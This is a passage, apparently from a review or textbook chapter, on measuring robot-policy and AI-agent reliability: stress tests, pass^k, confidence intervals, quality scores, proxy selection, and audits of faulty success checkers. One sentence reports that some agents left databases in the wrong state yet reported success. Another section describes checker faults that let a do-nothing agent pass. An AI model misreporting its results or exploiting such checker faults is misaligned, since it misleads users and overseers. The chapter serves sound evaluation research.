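|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| ACT, policy A | 100 | 91 | 53 |
| ACT, policy B | 70 | 58 | 36 |
| ACT, policy C | 62 | 44 | 14 |
| Diffusion Policy | 68 | 73 | 54 |

Policy A matched the expert perfectly at normal speed but fell 31 percentage points behind at double speed, even though the demonstrations covered that speed. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 297 helped mainly at normal speed, where successes with policy A's training set-up rose from 27 to 100. At double speed, they rose only from 46 to 53.

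The stage counts show where policy A failed at double speed. It grasped and lifted the parcel in all 100 rollouts, got it to the holder in 94 and inserted it in 89, but the parcel ended up properly in place in only 53. In 35 of the 47 failures, the parcel was misaligned in the holder.

To look for the cause, Enwerem and colleagues let policy A grasp the parcel, then moved its hand as the expert had. The hand never lost the parcel on the way, but only 64 of 100 attempts succeeded, compared with 95 after the expert's grasps, so replacing the policy's later commands didn't close the gap. The experiment can't separate the effect of a slightly different grasp from what happened when the parcel touched the holder.

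### Changing the layout and the objects

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how far a robot's scene can differ from the demonstration before imitation fails. The robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to achieve the same result in its own scene. The table describes the four levels of difference, using a video of someone steeping a tea bag as the example, and gives average success rates on a real two-armed robot.

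| Level | What differs from the video | Tea example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing that matters for the task | The tea bag is in the same place. | 42% |
| L1 | The layout | The tea bag is in front of the robot instead of on its right. | 42% |
| L2 | The look or shape of the objects | There are loose tea leaves. | 39% |
| L3 | The kind of object and how to use it | There is matcha powder, which the robot has to mix. | 29% |

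The rates are averages over four models, each fine-tuned on ten demonstrations per task, and people judged the results. About two-thirds of the drop from L2 to L3 comes from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29%, while ACT stayed at 33%. The evidence that L3 is harder is therefore strong for XSkill, the best model, but weak for the others.

Renaming the symbols in a planning problem is a similar test for language models.

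### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is dependable. Suppose two agents both average 50%, but a consistent one always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while an erratic one has a 50% chance on every task. With eight attempts per task, the consistent agent succeeds all eight times on half of the tasks, and the erratic agent does so on only 0.4%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticises evaluations that don't compare repeated runs and so can't distinguish these agents.

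Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k, which is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 8 successes in 10 attempts and $k=3$, the estimate of pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, is 56/120, or about 0.47. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which coverage also measures. Pass@k suits a developer who can generate many answers and keep one that passes a check, but not an airline whose agent may cancel the wrong flight on the first attempt.

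In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at shop requests, but its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at the same request, was only about 25%. If every request had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have handled some requests quite reliably.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as insurance claims and hotel bookings. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and got all 20 right on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but got all 20 right on only 17.6% of tasks. The two models were 9 points apart in average success and 30 points apart in the share of tasks they got right every time. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but every time on only 10.9%.

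Most failures involved problems with tools. The agents often didn't recover from an error or a failed search, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. In about a tenth of failures on average, the agent changed the database but left it in the wrong state, for example by updating the wrong record, and some of these agents still reported success.

### How many attempts are enough?

Ten successes in ten attempts don't show that a policy always works. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the results:

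$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. After 10 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is $10/(10+1.96^2)$, so the true rate could be as low as about 72%. The lower end rises to 89% after 30 successes in 30 attempts and to 96% after 100 in 100. Comparing policies takes even more data, with about 200 attempts per policy needed to detect a difference between true rates of 80% and 90% with reasonable confidence.

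Both policies should run from the same starting states, so that neither gets an easier set. McNemar's test then uses only the starting states where one policy succeeds and the other fails.

 

At double speed in the parcel task, only the expert succeeded from 42 of the 100 starting states, and only policy A succeeded from 11. Equally good policies would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the same test to software agents, comparing whether an agent solves a task in every run before and after a change of settings.

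An evaluator learns less from repeated attempts at one task than from attempts at new tasks. Li and colleagues ran each model 10,140 times. The standard error for Claude Opus 5 was 1.9 percentage points when they resampled whole tasks, but would have been about 0.5 if the attempts had been independent. An evaluator also can't use extra rollouts of one policy to predict how the next training run will turn out, as the three ACT policies show.

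### What a success rate leaves out

A peg that slides straight into its hole and a peg that first pushes the box aside both count as successes. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, developed a score for such differences. Their method compares 30 successful simulated demonstrations and finds where the relative positions of objects hardly vary, as when a peg lines up with its hole. It then penalises a rollout for straying further than the demonstrations did in those respects. If $\bar c$ is the average penalty, the score is

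$$Q=\gamma\,e^{-\bar c/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 if the objects end up in the right place and 0 otherwise.

Fifteen people rated 105 simulated rollouts, 81 of them successful, from 1 to 5. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the average rating. A correlation of 1 is ideal.

| Measure | All rollouts | Successful rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Genua and colleagues' score | 0.81 | 0.61 |
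| Learned estimate of progress | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vision-language model judging the video | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Shorter path of the hand | not compared | 0.42 |
| Smoother motion | not compared | 0.33 |

A measure can score well over all rollouts just by separating successes from failures, so the right-hand column is a better test of whether it captures quality. The new score did best overall, but for closing a drawer, where precise positions matter less, smoothness agreed better with the ratings.

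Like other comparisons with demonstrations, the score penalises valid strategies that appear in none of the demonstrations. It also works only for rigid objects and for tasks simple enough for a program to demonstrate.

### When the checker is wrong

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checkers for 142 tasks in three simulated robot benchmarks. A language-model agent compared each instruction with the checker's code, looked for states the checker might misjudge and built them in the simulator. A separate model then judged images of the results without seeing the code. The audit found 61 faults in 49 tasks, and two people confirmed all of them. In 40 cases the checker accepted an attempt that didn't fulfil the instruction, and in 21 it rejected one that did.

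The faults had five causes:

- 17 checkers left out a condition. One accepted a bottle that the robot had lifted but not shaken.
- 16 relied on an indirect signal. One counted an object as placed when the gripper received the command to open, although the fingers still held it in the air.
- 15 added a condition that the instruction doesn't mention, such as holding two bottles at the centre of the table.
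- 10 accepted too wide a range of positions.
- 3 gave their verdict too early, for example while a stack of blocks was toppling.

Benchmark authors often test a checker by confirming that it accepts the expert's attempts. This test can't reveal that the checker is missing a condition, such as requiring the bottle to be shaken, because the expert always meets that condition.

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same rollouts again. Verdicts changed for up to 9.1% of a policy's rollouts, but the policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks. Results on single tasks changed far more. One policy's success rate on a bell-pressing task fell from 95% to 20%, and another policy lost all its successes because its gripper had stopped above the bell.

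Checkers for software agents have similar faults. In *τ-bench*, the agent should refuse some requests and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Some of these errors came from faulty checkers and others from broken tasks.

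*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from a later version of *τ-bench* in which an agent had to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of the customer's other flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker required "1628".

Expert review reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, and 500 were kept. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

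An evaluator can test a checker on attempts whose correct verdict is known:

1. It should accept the expert's attempt.
2. It should accept a valid attempt that takes a different route.
3. It should reject an attempt that does nothing, or one that stops just before the end.
4. It should reject an attempt that reaches the goal but breaks a prohibition on the way.

Zhang and colleagues also remove one condition from a checker and confirm that at least one test attempt exposes the change. If none does, the test attempts cannot show whether that condition works.

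### Testing a cheap proxy

Because rollouts are expensive, developers often want a cheaper measure, or proxy, that predicts their results. They can test it on policies whose success rates they already know. Rank correlation measures how well the proxy orders the whole set. For $n$ policies without ties, it is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's rank by success and its rank by the proxy. Selection regret measures the cost of relying on the proxy to choose. It is the success rate of the best policy minus that of the policy the proxy ranks highest. The two can disagree sharply:

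| Policy | Success rate | Rank by proxy X | Rank by proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 58% | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 56% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 54% | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 52% | 6 | 2 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.94 | −0.14 |
| Selection regret | | 30 points | 0 points |

Proxy X ranks the policies almost perfectly, but its top-ranked policy is 30 points worse than the best one. Most of Proxy Y's ranking is wrong, but the mistakes are between policies that hardly differ in performance. In Huang and colleagues' simulated tests, choosing by ordinary action error gave a regret (the gap between the chosen policy and the best one) of 42.5 points, while choosing by Critical Interval MSE gave zero regret.

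The test policies should resemble the ones the developer will choose between, because differences in the amount of training data can make a proxy look better than it is, as in Cowling's experiment. An evaluator should also rerun the best policy and the selected policy before calculating the regret, to reduce the effect of luck.

Some measures are useful for ruling out attempts but not for ranking them. Enwerem and colleagues checked whether the fingers' contacts with the parcel could resist a push or twist in any direction, a property called force closure. None of the 414 grasps without it led to success. But when they compared a successful attempt with a failed one, the successful attempt scored better on a graded version of this measure only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

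### What each measure offers

The costs below assume that a simulator or robot is already available.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out action error or cross-entropy | Closeness to the expert on recorded states | Situations the policy's own actions create, and rare decisive errors | Very low, with no rollouts |
| Error in critical intervals | Closeness where precision matters | Valid alternatives and recovery | Low, plus the work of finding the intervals |
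| Success rate | How often the policy meets all the requirements | Where and why attempts fail | Often 100 or more rollouts per policy |
| Success at each stage | Where attempts stop | Causes that lie in earlier stages | The same rollouts, plus a check for each stage |
| Temporal logic margin | Broken rules, wrong order and near misses | Rules nobody wrote down and events no sensor recorded | The same rollouts, plus formulas and sensors |
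| Stress tests | Dependence on starting state, speed, layout or objects | Changes nobody tried | A new set of rollouts for each condition |
| pass^k | Consistency on the same task | The reason results vary | At least $k$ attempts per task |
| Quality score from demonstrations | Differences in precision between successful attempts | Good strategies that no demonstration contains | About 30 demonstrations and accurate object positions |
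| Search for cliff tokens | Where a written answer lost its chance of being right | Problems the model could never solve | Dozens of continuations per token |
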